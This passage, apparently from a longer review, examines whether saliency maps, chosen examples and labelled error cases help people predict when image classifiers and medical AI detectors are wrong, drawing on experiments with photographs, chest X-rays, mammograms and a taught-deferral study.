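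There were 15 conditions. People saw well-chosen examples, examples of mixed quality, or none. They saw no maps, maps in the form of a coloured overlay, or maps that blurred the unimportant parts of the photograph. The two styles of map had much the same effect, so the main results pool them. Finally, some people saw the real names of the categories and others saw only "Category A" and "Category B". (Everyone in this last group had examples, since they would otherwise have had nothing to go on.)

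### Choosing examples for a simulated learner

To choose the examples, Yang and colleagues used Bayesian Teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson for a particular learner. A program simulates the learner, tries out many possible sets of examples on it, and prefers the sets that lead it to the classifier's answer. The probability of choosing a set is

P(set) = L(set) ÷ (the sum of L over all candidate sets),

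where L(set) is the probability that the simulated learner, after seeing that set, gives the same answer as the classifier.

In one trial, the photograph showed a barn with a weathervane, and the classifier's answer was "flagpole". Each candidate set consisted of two photographs of flagpoles and two of barns. The simulated learner converts every photograph into a list of numbers that describe its features. It then calculates how well the new photograph fits each pair, and the fit is best when the new photograph's features are close to the average of the pair. From these two fits,

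L(set) = fit with the flagpoles ÷ (fit with the flagpoles + fit with the barns).

With invented numbers for three candidate sets, the calculation goes like this:

| Set | Fit with its flagpoles | Fit with its barns | L(set) | P(set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 53% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 35% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 12% |

Set A might contain flagpoles that rise above rooftops, and barns that look nothing like the one in the photograph. Set C might contain two barns very similar to it. The program picks set A because it makes "flagpole" seem like the natural answer, even though it is wrong.

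For the experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs from each category, which gave a million possible sets per trial. The well-chosen examples came from sets that scored above 0.8. The comparison condition, which they called "random", used sets with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. About half of the "random" sets therefore steered the simulated learner away from the classifier's answer, so the experiment partly compares helpful examples with misleading ones.

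The simulated learner was also an odd stand-in for a person, because it had the same architecture and trained features as the classifier. Yang and colleagues justified this choice by pointing out that ResNet-50 reproduces human labels well. But the lesson was meant to show people where the classifier's answers differ from their own, and a copy of the classifier has no such differences to learn.

The saliency maps came from a similar calculation, with pixels in place of photographs. The program hid random parts of the photograph in 1,000 ways and recorded the probability the classifier then assigned to a given category. The map is the average of the 1,000 masks, with more weight on those that left the probability high. For the main photograph, the category was the classifier's answer. Both the map and the chosen examples therefore contained a hint about that answer, but people had to work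 out how to interpret the hint.

The labels on the examples gave no such hint. Each pair was labelled with the category it came from, or with "Category A" or "Category B", and the examples' saliency maps showed which pixels supported that category. The classifier's answers to the examples were not shown, so none of the examples revealed an error.

### Expecting the classifier to see a barn

The 76 people who had real category names but no other help correctly predicted 85.3% of the classifier's correct answers and only 32.5% of its errors. Their overall fidelity was 49.8%, no better than chance. Yang and colleagues attribute this to belief projection, in which people who see a barn, for example, assume that the classifier will also label it a barn.

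Seven raters judged how familiar each pair of categories was by whether they could match photographs to the two names. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, but many would struggle to tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier. The more familiar the categories were, the better people predicted the classifier's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors. This also fits belief projection, because people who recognise a barn are more confident that the classifier will answer "barn".

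But a person could produce all these results without believing that the classifier thinks as people do. Suppose you know that a robot sometimes makes mistakes, but not when. If you expect it to be right more than half the time, your best guess for every photograph is the true category. You will then "predict" an error only when you misread the photograph yourself, which happens more often with terriers than with barns. On this reading, the 32.5% reflects the difficulty of the photographs and not any ability to spot errors. The experiment can't distinguish this reasonable strategy from a mistaken belief about the classifier.

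Questions without a correct answer offer a cleaner test. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make choices in nine economic problems and then predict what GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a user. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions. In one problem, they could give some of 100 tokens to a stranger. They gave 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49 on average. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's.

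People's predictions also varied with their own preferences. Those who gave away 10 more tokens than others predicted that GPT-4o would give away about 3.5 more. Their choices also predicted what they expected in a 200-token version they had not played, so they were not simply repeating an earlier answer. The tendency was about as strong when another 300 people predicted the choices of other humans, and He, Shorrer and Xia found no evidence that experience with AI reduced it much. Using your own choice as a guide is reasonable when you know little else, but it made people's predictions about GPT-4o badly wrong.

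People also seem to assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school maths problems. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no worse on the problems that people found hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to fail more often on those problems. Difficulty affected their predictions about half as strongly as it affected other participants' predictions about a human.

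In a further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI. After each choice, they learned whether it had succeeded. The AI was better than the human on one type of problem and worse on the other. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for both types when it had a name and a chatbot-like manner, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box". Calling a classifier a robot, as the 2021 instructions did, may therefore encourage some projection.

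However, people don't always react more strongly when AI fails at something easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and introduced errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The study measured how much people used the tool, so they may still have misjudged where it would fail.

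### Examples and maps together

The main comparison in the 2021 experiment was between the 76 people who had no help and 66 people who had all three kinds of help: real category names, well-chosen examples, and saliency maps.

| | No help | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Sensitivity (classifier right) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Specificity (classifier wrong) | 32.5% | 44.0% |

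All three differences were statistically significant. People with the full package caught more errors, but they also expected errors that didn't happen. They still missed more than half of the real errors, and varied more from person to person than people without help.

The package seems to have conveyed something about individual photographs, rather than just confusing people and making them guess. Guessing pulls both sensitivity and specificity towards 50%. To raise specificity from 32.5% to 44.0% this way, people would have had to guess on about two-thirds of the trials, which would have lowered their sensitivity to about 62%, but it was 78.9%. However, signal detection theory, which separates people's general suspicion from their ability to tell cases apart, allows other interpretations of these numbers.

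### Examples and maps apart

The saliency maps account for most of the gain. Averaged over all the conditions, they multiplied the odds of correctly predicting an error (specificity) by about 1.5 and cut the odds of correctly predicting a right answer (sensitivity) by a little over 40%. Applied to the scores of people without help, those changes would give a specificity of about 43% and a sensitivity of about 77%, close to what the full package achieved.

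If the map of the barn picture is bright on the weathervane and dim on the building, a person can infer that the classifier may not have answered "barn". The person has to know what a barn looks like, which fits the finding that the maps helped most with errors on familiar categories. But a classifier can rely on strange parts of a picture and still be right, and then the map leads people to wrongly expect a mistake.

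Showing people examples made no significant difference by itself, whether the classifier was right or wrong. When the classifier was right, well-chosen examples more than doubled the odds that someone would predict its answer correctly, compared with the "random" ones. That is enough to raise a person's chance of a correct prediction from 80% to about 90%. Well-chosen examples brought no significant gain when the classifier was wrong.

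People can predict the classifier's answer more easily when it is right, because examples that suggest its answer also suggest the correct one. When it is wrong, they have to infer its mistake from four photographs, for example that it will label an obvious barn as a flagpole.

The examples may also have taught people about the categories and nothing about the classifier. Someone who can't tell two terrier breeds apart can learn the difference from four photographs and then name the right breed more often. If that is all they learn, they should get better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. Yang and colleagues found this pattern for unfamiliar categories.

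The simulated learner also failed on the classifier's errors. Its scores predicted which sets of examples would help real people when the classifier was right, but had no relation to people's success when it was wrong. Those errors matter most to someone deciding when to override an AI. In a separate study with 74 people, Yang and colleagues asked which of two pairs of examples had influenced the classifier more. Against a chance rate of 50%, people picked the well-chosen pair over a random one 53% of the time and over a deliberately misleading one 64% of the time.

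Three of the five researchers later replaced the simulated learner with a theory of how people read saliency maps. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, acknowledged that the earlier learner's predictions had correlated only weakly with people's answers. They proposed that people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves. To test this, they asked one set of participants to draw around the parts of each photograph that mattered for each of two labels. They then combined the drawings with the predictions of people who had seen no map:

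P(label, given the map) ∝ P(label, without a map) × P(map, given the label)

The last term is larger when the map resembles the drawings for that label. In one trial, seeing a map moved people from expecting "toaster" to expecting "quill", which was the classifier's answer. If 70% of people expect "toaster" and 30% expect "quill" without a map, and the map is four times as likely for a quill as for a toaster, the scores are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "toaster" and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for "quill". The theory then predicts that 1.2 / 1.9, or 63%, of people who see the map will expect "quill".

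The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual success (0.86, where 1 is perfect). Part of this accuracy must come from the theory's starting point, the answers of real people who saw the same photographs without maps, but its predictions were significantly better than those answers alone. The theory can also explain why maps mislead, as with the dump truck in the question-answering experiments. A map that resembles what people would have drawn themselves strengthens their expectation, even when that expectation is false.

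This 2022 experiment used maps without examples, and its results were similar to those from 2021. The classifier got 30 of the 89 photographs right and 59 wrong. Without maps, people expected it to be right on 73% of trials. Maps raised fidelity by about 14 percentage points on the classifier's errors and lowered it by about 3 on its correct answers. They didn't help reliably, and fidelity fell on 33 of the 89 photographs.

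Müller (2024) found a similar pattern in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies of saliency maps. When the task was about the AI, such as predicting its answer, the maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong, if they helped at all. When people had to classify the image themselves, the maps helped less often, and usually only when the AI was right. Many studies found no effect or a harmful one, and how the maps were made mattered surprisingly little. The review includes the 2022 experiment, so it is not wholly independent support. Still, it suggests that a map that helps people predict the AI's errors won't necessarily help them make better decisions.

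### A classifier that is usually right

Two-thirds of the test photographs in the 2021 experiment were errors. This made the package look better than it would with most useful classifiers, because it gave people many chances to benefit from their extra suspicion and few chances to suffer from it. The formula for fidelity shows what would happen at other error rates if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. For a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time:

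no help: 0.9 × 85.3% + 0.1 × 32.5% = 80.0%

examples and maps: 0.9 × 78.9% + 0.1 × 44.0% = 75.4%

The five-point gain becomes a loss of almost five points. At other error rates, the results are:

| Classifier's error rate | Fidelity without help | Fidelity with examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.4% |
| 20% | 74.7% | 71.9% |
| 36% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| 50% | 58.9% | 61.4% |
| 67% | 50.1% | 55.6% |

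(The last row differs slightly from the fidelity that Yang and colleagues reported, probably because they estimated the three measures in separate statistical models.)

The package lowers sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on a share 1 − *e* of the cases, where *e* is the error rate, and raises specificity by 11.4 points on the remaining share *e*. The loss and gain balance when 6.4 × (1 − *e*) = 11.4 × *e*, which gives a break-even error rate of about 36%. With the figures from the 2022 experiment, it would be about 18%, though the 3-point loss in that calculation is small and imprecise.

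Fidelity weights both kinds of mistake equally, but users may consider one worse. In 1,000 cases with a 10% error rate, the package would help a person anticipate about 11 more of the 100 errors, but make them wrongly expect an error in about 57 more of the 900 correct cases. That trade is worth making if missing an error is more than five times as bad as a false suspicion. This could easily be true if a missed error injures someone and a false suspicion only takes a few minutes to check.

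The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate classifier, which is doubtful. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had people search for a T among similar shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around anything it classified as a T. The AI's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%, and participants received no feedback. People were less likely to notice the AI's mistakes when it was very accurate. They had particular trouble when it failed to mark a T, since they had to search the whole picture to discover the error.

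Rare targets cause similar problems without an AI adviser. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed 51.1% of the targets on average when 10% of the items were targets. As targets became more common, labellers missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

If the same thing happened with the maps, people would catch fewer than 44% of a good classifier's errors but would also raise fewer false suspicions, so the overall loss could be smaller or larger than five points. The effect might also be weaker than in these two studies, because Matzen's participants could see the AI's output and get a sense of how often it was wrong, whereas people in the 2021 experiment never saw the classifier's answers.

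## Radiologists predicting and certifying a collapsed-lung detector

In the experiment with barns and flagpoles, none of the examples showed the classifier making a mistake. Folke and colleagues, from the same research group, included mistakes in a later study of chest X-rays. They showed doctors a new film alongside four labelled cases, two of which the AI had misdiagnosed, and asked them either to predict the AI's diagnosis or to decide whether to approve the AI for similar films. The study is small, but its approval task comes close to a comparison that a hospital would want, between saliency maps with labelled cases and saliency maps alone.

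### Eight participants and a detector

The participants were a medical student and seven radiology residents, one from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and six from Guy's and St Thomas' in London. The residents had three years of experience on average. All eight worked online on their own computers.

The detector was a neural network called AlbuNet, which had learned from X-rays on which radiologists had marked the regions of pneumothorax. It works in two steps. First it gives every pixel a probability of showing pneumothorax, and then it turns these probabilities into one answer for the whole film. The original second step counted the pixels above one cut-off and checked whether the count exceeded another. Folke and colleagues made both cut-offs gradual. In their version, the probability for the film is the largest value that any pixel reaches in the formula

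s(*w*₁*a* − *b*₁) × s(*w*₂*r* − *b*₂).

Here *a* is the pixel's own probability, and *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the number of suspicious pixels and with this pixel's rank among them. The S-shaped function *s* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the training films determine the two *w*s and two *b*s. A film therefore needs many suspicious pixels to get a high probability. The new version was right on 90% of films, and the original on 86%.

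The saliency map in this study was a picture of the pixel probabilities, from black for 0 to white for 1. Most of the maps in the earlier experiments were estimates of which parts of an image had influenced an answer. This one shows the only numbers the detector uses to calculate its answer. A doctor who sees an almost black map can therefore guess that the detector's answer was "absent", even if she knows nothing about its track record.

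### One film in each block

The experiment had three blocks of eight films. Each block contained two collapsed lungs the detector had found, two healthy lungs it had cleared, two false alarms and two misses. The detector was therefore wrong on half the films, although its normal error rate was about one in ten.

The prediction block came first. A participant looked at a new film, zooming in or inverting the colours if she wished, and gave her own diagnosis on a sliding scale from "certain" absence to "certain" presence. She then went through four past films, one at a time and always in the same order. With invented probabilities, a set might look like this:

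| Past film | True diagnosis | Detector's answer | Detector's probability of pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Present | Present | 97% |
| True negative | Absent | Absent | 2% |
| False positive | Absent | Present | 88% |
| False negative | Present | Absent | 9% |

Each past film also had its saliency map. A Bayesian Teaching program had chosen these films to suit the new one. Next she saw the new film with its own map. A final screen showed her diagnosis again, along with small versions of all the films, and she predicted the detector's answer on another sliding scale. She then learned how accurate her prediction had been.

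In the certification block with cases, the radiologist saw the same material for each film, plus the detector's answer. She said whether she would certify the detector for similar images and whether she agreed with its diagnosis, and she picked her reasons from a list that included "the robot looked in the right place". In the other certification block, she answered the same questions but saw only the new film, its saliency map and the detector's answer.

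Folke and colleagues matched the 16 certification films in pairs that looked alike and had the same outcome, such as two misses. They randomly assigned one film from each pair to each block and randomized the order of the two blocks.

### Six predictions out of eight

Participants predicted the detector's answer correctly on 6 of the 8 films on average, with individual scores ranging from 5 to 7. Guessing would average 4. A participant who read every film correctly and assumed the detector would agree with her (belief projection) would also score 4, because the detector was right on exactly four films. If she misread some films, she would fail to predict some of the detector's correct answers but match some of its errors, so she would still average 4 unless her mistakes tended to coincide with the detector's.

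Participants' mistakes and the detector's might well coincide, since some films are hard for everyone. The participants' diagnoses were shaky, as their ratings of collapsed and healthy lungs differed by only about 21 points on the 100-point scale. Folke and colleagues therefore checked whether these diagnoses could account for participants' predictions of the detector's answers. A statistical model that also included the detector's actual answer fitted the predictions clearly better than one with the participant's diagnosis alone, so participants had picked up something about the detector's answers that didn't come from their own reading of the film.

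The experiment can't show what led the radiologists to the six correct predictions, because nobody made predictions with the map alone or with no help. The map may well explain them, since it nearly reveals the answer, so they are no evidence that the labelled cases helped.

Participants' predictions leaned towards their own diagnoses when the detector answered "present" but had no relation to them when it answered "absent", which fits the idea that people were reading the map. A dark map could have made the detector's answer clear, while a bright patch left people unsure whether it was big enough to mean "present". The evidence for this difference was weak, however, and Folke and colleagues describe it as a difference between the detector's correct and wrong answers, although their model separated "present" from "absent".

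### Certification with and without cases

The eight participants made 128 certification decisions, half of them about correct answers:

| Detector's answer | Certified | Not certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 18 | 72% |
| Wrong | 25 | 39 | 39% |

Participants clearly approved the detector's correct answers more often than its wrong ones. The odds of approval were 46 to 18 when the detector was right and 25 to 39 when it was wrong, an odds ratio of about 4. Folke and colleagues report a ratio of 5.12, with a 95% interval from 2.21 to 10.72, from a model that allows for some people approving more readily than others.

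But they did so about equally well in both blocks. A model that accounted for whether the labelled cases were on screen predicted the decisions slightly worse than one that ignored it. Folke and colleagues conclude there was no reliable difference.

With so few decisions, only a very large difference would have been visible. Each block contained 32 decisions about correct answers and 32 about wrong ones. If *p* is the usual share of approvals, two groups of 32 have to differ by about

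1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 32)

before the difference is statistically significant. This comes to 22 percentage points for correct answers (*p* = 0.72), 24 for wrong ones (*p* = 0.39), and just under 25 at most. Even a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the difference would have to be well over 30 points. The formula treats the decisions as unrelated, and the study was probably somewhat more precise than that because the same people judged matched films in both blocks.

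Effects in the earlier experiments were mostly smaller. Feedback added 13 points to failure prediction in the image question-answering study, and examples and maps together added about 11 points to specificity in the study with photographs. Folke and colleagues would have needed about 50 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point effect on certification.

Another problem, which more participants wouldn't have solved, is that everyone had studied labelled cases before they reached the map-only films. They had all seen 32 in the prediction block, 16 of them errors, and those who did the certification block with cases before the map-only block had seen another 32. If people learn from labelled cases and remember what they learned, they would have used it in the map-only block too, and the two blocks would look alike however well the cases had worked. The comparison therefore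 shows only whether keeping cases on the screen helps people who have already studied many of them.

### Approving what one agrees with

Participants mostly certified the detector when they agreed with its diagnosis. Folke and colleagues explicitly asked six of the eight participants whether they agreed. Those six made 96 decisions, and apparently only eight of those decisions departed from the rule "certify if you agree". Participants also gave agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong answer, so in those cases they had probably misjudged the film too.

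Someone who follows this rule strictly is as good at certification as at diagnosis. Suppose a doctor reads 70% of films correctly, both when the detector is right and when it is wrong. She will approve 70% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives an odds ratio of (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.7), or 5.4. The study found about the same ratio, which she could achieve without knowing anything about the detector, so the result is weak evidence that participants understood when to trust it.

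The rule also makes the detector less useful, because a doctor who approves it only when it matches her own reading gains nothing from it on the films she gets wrong.

In three of the eight exceptions, participants certified the detector despite disagreeing with it. Their comments suggest that they thought it had the right answer for the film as a whole, but was too confident or not confident enough about another part of the lung. In the other five, they agreed with the detector but refused to certify it. Some thought the map showed that it had based its answer on the wrong area. Others wrote that it had been doing badly on a certain type of film, such as those taken after lung surgery, so they wouldn't approve it for similar ones even though it was right this time.

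That last reason requires knowledge of the detector's record. To learn that the detector tends to fail on lungs after surgery, a doctor needs to know the true diagnosis for earlier films and notice what the failures have in common. She can't learn this from a saliency map alone. At least one or two participants noticed such a pattern, judging by their comments, but there are too few comments to show how often this happens. The study scored these thoughtful refusals as mistakes.

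In the abstract, Folke and colleagues write that medical experts who saw the explanations successfully predicted the AI and certified it more often when it was right, "indicating appropriate trust". Both findings are accurate, but neither comes from comparing people who had explanations with people who didn't. The only comparison between more and less help was between the certification blocks, and they leave it out of the abstract. In the discussion, they go further and conclude that the explanations help experts predict the AI, though they acknowledge that their sample was modest and that they tested only one disease and one type of image.

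### Example films for more doctors

A study with many more doctors also found little difference between examples and saliency maps. For *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) recruited 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each kind of help. Each X-ray showed one of four conditions, including pneumothorax, and the AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

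| Help | Physicians' accuracy, AI right | Physicians' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI's diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| AI's diagnosis and four example films | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the example films worked best, but chance could easily explain a lead of four or five points. When the AI was wrong, none of the help made a noticeable difference. The wrong advice did little harm, since physicians without AI did just as badly on these films, which were probably difficult.

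The examples were confirmed cases of whatever disease the AI had named. They didn't include the AI's answers to earlier films, so nobody could have learned from them where the AI fails.

### Training clinicians on an AI's errors

Other researchers have shown clinicians an AI's errors before they start to use it. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, introduced 20 radiologists and residents to an AI that looks for lung nodules on CT scans. The tutorial used three scans to show false alarms, misses and obvious cancers that the AI had found. One version also asked four questions and gave feedback on the answers. Participants correctly answered an average of 5.7 of 11 questions about the AI's abilities before the tutorial and 8.6 afterwards. Neither the extra questions nor using the AI on seven more scans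 made a significant difference.

Radiologists can evidently learn facts about an AI from three well-chosen scans. It's less clear that those facts improve their decisions, because every participant took some version of the tutorial. Participants gave the right follow-up advice in 100 of 140 assessments with the AI's help, up from 94 without it. The version of the tutorial didn't affect how often they changed their minds.

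Clinicians have to recognise an AI's good advice as well as its errors, and a much larger study in breast screening suggests that this is hard. In British screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and a further reading called arbitration settles disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used an AI as the second reader of past mammograms from about 45,600 women, and 22 people arbitrated in pairs.

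The pairs were good at rejecting the AI's false alarms. Arbitration raised the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. But the pairs also overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged for recall, and 80 of these women's cancers were found only later, either between screenings or at the next round about three years later. Some of the rejections were reasonable, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had not marked it correctly. But in 24 others, the AI had marked only the cancer.

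Like the participants in the pneumothorax study, these readers seem to have approved what they could confirm for themselves. When the AI can detect something that people can't, this habit leads readers to reject its advice where it would help most.

Learning overall accuracy scores can give radiologists reason to defer to an AI more often, but not a way to tell on which scans, and it doesn't seem to improve their accuracy much. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists diagnose prostate cancer from 75 MRI scans, first alone and then with an AI's answer. They initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 scans each, and switched to its answer on fewer than five. When they overruled it, they were right only 44% of the time. At least 30 days later, they learned their own accuracy, the AI's, and their accuracy with its help, then did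 another round in which they saw the AI's answer from the start. They followed it more often, but on the 50 scans common to both rounds, their accuracy with the AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, compared with 70.0% for the AI alone.

General courses about AI leave a similar gap. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those with error-free advice, after statistical adjustment. The training may have reduced the harm from the errors, which the trial couldn't test without an untrained group, but it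 didn't prevent it.

### Which errors to show

Introducing people to an AI only through its successes could be worse than giving them no introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No group began with a mixture of successes and errors, so the faultless start may not have caused these drops, but people in the hotel-review tutorials had the same kind of start.

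Misses need as much attention as false alarms, which at least direct the reader to a spot she can check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports a study in which readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at these images.

*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) is a collection of real chest X-rays that a course could use. It shows the films with the output of a commercial AI and the later findings. The AI mistook nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on for nodules, and flagged an underexposed film of a healthy patient. A radiologist can recognise these failure patterns at a glance, but Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues didn't test whether studying them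 changes anyone's decisions.

Such lessons may not carry over from one product to another. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* also complained of false alarms from nipple shadows, but they named heart-monitor leads as another common cause. In the collection by Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues, these leads did not cause the AI to make errors.

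Showing people an AI's errors may make them trust it too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. In the pneumothorax study, the detector was wrong on half of the labelled cases, five times its normal error rate. That mix gives people more errors to learn from, but a course that uses it should also tell them how rare errors normally are.

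The cases can also go out of date. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review AI failures one by one, as surgeons do with deaths and complications at regular conferences. It notes that suppliers update these systems and that failures can be hard to reproduce afterwards. A hospital that trains its radiologists on last year's errors would need to check that the current version still makes them.

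## Learning where a model fails from nine solved questions

The participants who noticed that the pneumothorax detector often failed on films taken after lung surgery had found a failure pattern, a describable group of inputs on which a model errs unusually often. In an experiment published in 2022, Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach such patterns deliberately. A program chose nine labelled cases, and participants wrote a rule for each one about when to let the AI answer. Half of the participants wrote the right rules. But the taught group scored about the same overall as an untaught group that could see the AI's answers, and even people with the right rules often let the AI answer questions that it always got wrong.

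### Remembered cases and a rule to fall back on

The training is based on a simple model of the learner. She has some ability to answer each question herself and a rule for when to defer, which here means letting the AI answer for her. The training aims to improve only the rule, and Mozannar and colleagues assume it doesn't change her ability.

At the start she follows a prior rule, such as deferring whenever she thinks she is likely to be wrong. Each teaching case then adds a lesson, either "defer" or "answer it yourself", that applies to similar questions. How similar they have to be depends on the case's radius. (It is really a minimum similarity score, so a higher number means a smaller region.) When a new question falls outside every radius, she goes back to her prior rule. When it falls inside one or more, the nearby cases vote, with closer cases counting for more. She defers if

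(total similarity to nearby "defer" cases) ÷ (total similarity to all nearby cases) > ½.

Suppose a new question has a similarity of 0.7 to a remembered case about plants, from which she learned to answer herself, and 0.5 to one about politics, from which she learned to defer to the AI. If both lessons apply, deferring gets 0.5 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or 42%, of the total weight, so she answers the question herself.

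Mozannar and colleagues took the idea from psychological research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar experiences. They couldn't observe which questions a person finds similar, so they estimated this with a language model. The model converts each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding), and two passages count as similar if their numbers are close.

### Choosing the cases one at a time

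The program first works out the right lesson for every question in a large pool. The lesson is "defer" if the AI is at least as likely as the person to answer correctly. The program then builds the lesson plan greedily. At each step, it finds the case and radius that would immediately reduce the learner's expected errors the most, and adds that case to the plan.

In a hypothetical pool of ten questions, the AI is always right about politics and always wrong about plants. The learner gets 20% of questions with short passages wrong and 60% of those with long passages. Her initial rule is to defer to the AI on long passages.

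| Topic and passage | Number of questions | Expected errors with the prior rule | Expected errors after a lesson on each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, short | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Politics, long | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plants, short | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Plants, long | 3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| All | 10 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

A lesson about plants would prevent 1.2 errors and one about politics would prevent 0.6, so the program picks a plant question first and a politics question second. After that, no further question would help.

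The program must also choose the radius, which is the similarity above which the lesson applies. Say the other four plant questions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to the chosen one, and the closest politics question has 0.4. A cut-off of 0.7 would miss two plant questions, and a cut-off of 0.3 would include a politics question, for which the lesson is wrong. The program therefore sets the cut-off at 0.4. The learner will later see the questions on either side of it, the plant question at 0.6 and the politics question at 0.4, as contrasting cases.

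Greedy choices can miss the best combination, but Mozannar and colleagues proved a limit on how much this costs:

errors with the greedy set ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) × errors with the best set + (1/*e*) × errors with the prior rule.

Here 1/*e* is about 0.37, and the best set has the same number of cases as the greedy one. If the prior rule leads to 40 errors and the best nine cases would reduce them to 20, nine cases chosen greedily leave at most about 27. SP-LIME, the method that chose some of the hotel reviews, has the same 63% guarantee, because in both methods a case never brings more benefit when added later than it would have brought earlier. With nine cases to choose, each greedy pick therefore closes at least a ninth of the remaining gap to the best set.

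The proof holds only if each lesson is right for every pool question inside its radius. Otherwise, a new case could outvote a correct lesson and make the learner perform worse. The proof also assumes that she adopts the exact radius the program chose, and it applies only to the pool the cases came from.

In simulations, the method worked well when the program had accurate information about the learner. After 30 cases, simulated learners were 6.4 percentage points less accurate than they would have been with perfect deferral, compared with 16.7 points without teaching. But the shortfall was 13.5 points when the program didn't know which questions the learner tended to get wrong. The program didn't know this about the real participants either, but it probably mattered less for them because their AI was always right or always wrong on a given topic. In another simulation, with photographs, accuracy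 rose from 91.0% to 96.4% after eight chosen cases and to 95.3% after eight random ones, so chosen cases were only slightly better than random ones, as with the hotel reviews.

The advantage was smaller still with real models. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used four datasets to test a version of the greedy method without the consistency condition. They found ten regions with it and simulated a person who deferred correctly in each. Error rates were within one percentage point of those from ordinary clustering, which groups similar inputs. When they planted regions of good and bad performance in three of the datasets, the greedy method recovered them barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

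### Answer, check, compare, write

Learners worked through each of the nine cases in four steps. In the first, they answered the question or let the AI answer it, and in the second, they checked the result. In one example, the passage described two groups of plants, and the question was which group is native to more continents.

She then compared two contrasting questions. One, about the chemistry of clementines, came with a note that the AI was wrong on every question at least this similar to the plant question. The other, about an aquifer in Nebraska, marked where the AI became right again. Below them were ten words typical of the region, such as "shrubs", "species" and "flowering", which the program had picked using LIME, the word-highlighting method from the hotel-review study. Finally, she wrote a rule describing the region and whether to trust the AI there. Writing the rule makes people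 think about what the case has in common with others. Each person's rules also stayed on the screen beside the passage during the test, so they could consult them.

The contrasting cases can also mislead. The sample rule in the paper is "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography", although the intended topic was just plants. The mention of chemistry seems to come from the clementines example. The program is designed to show the least typical question in the region because it lies at the boundary, but this also makes it a poor guide to the region's main topic.

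### An AI that knew politics but not plants

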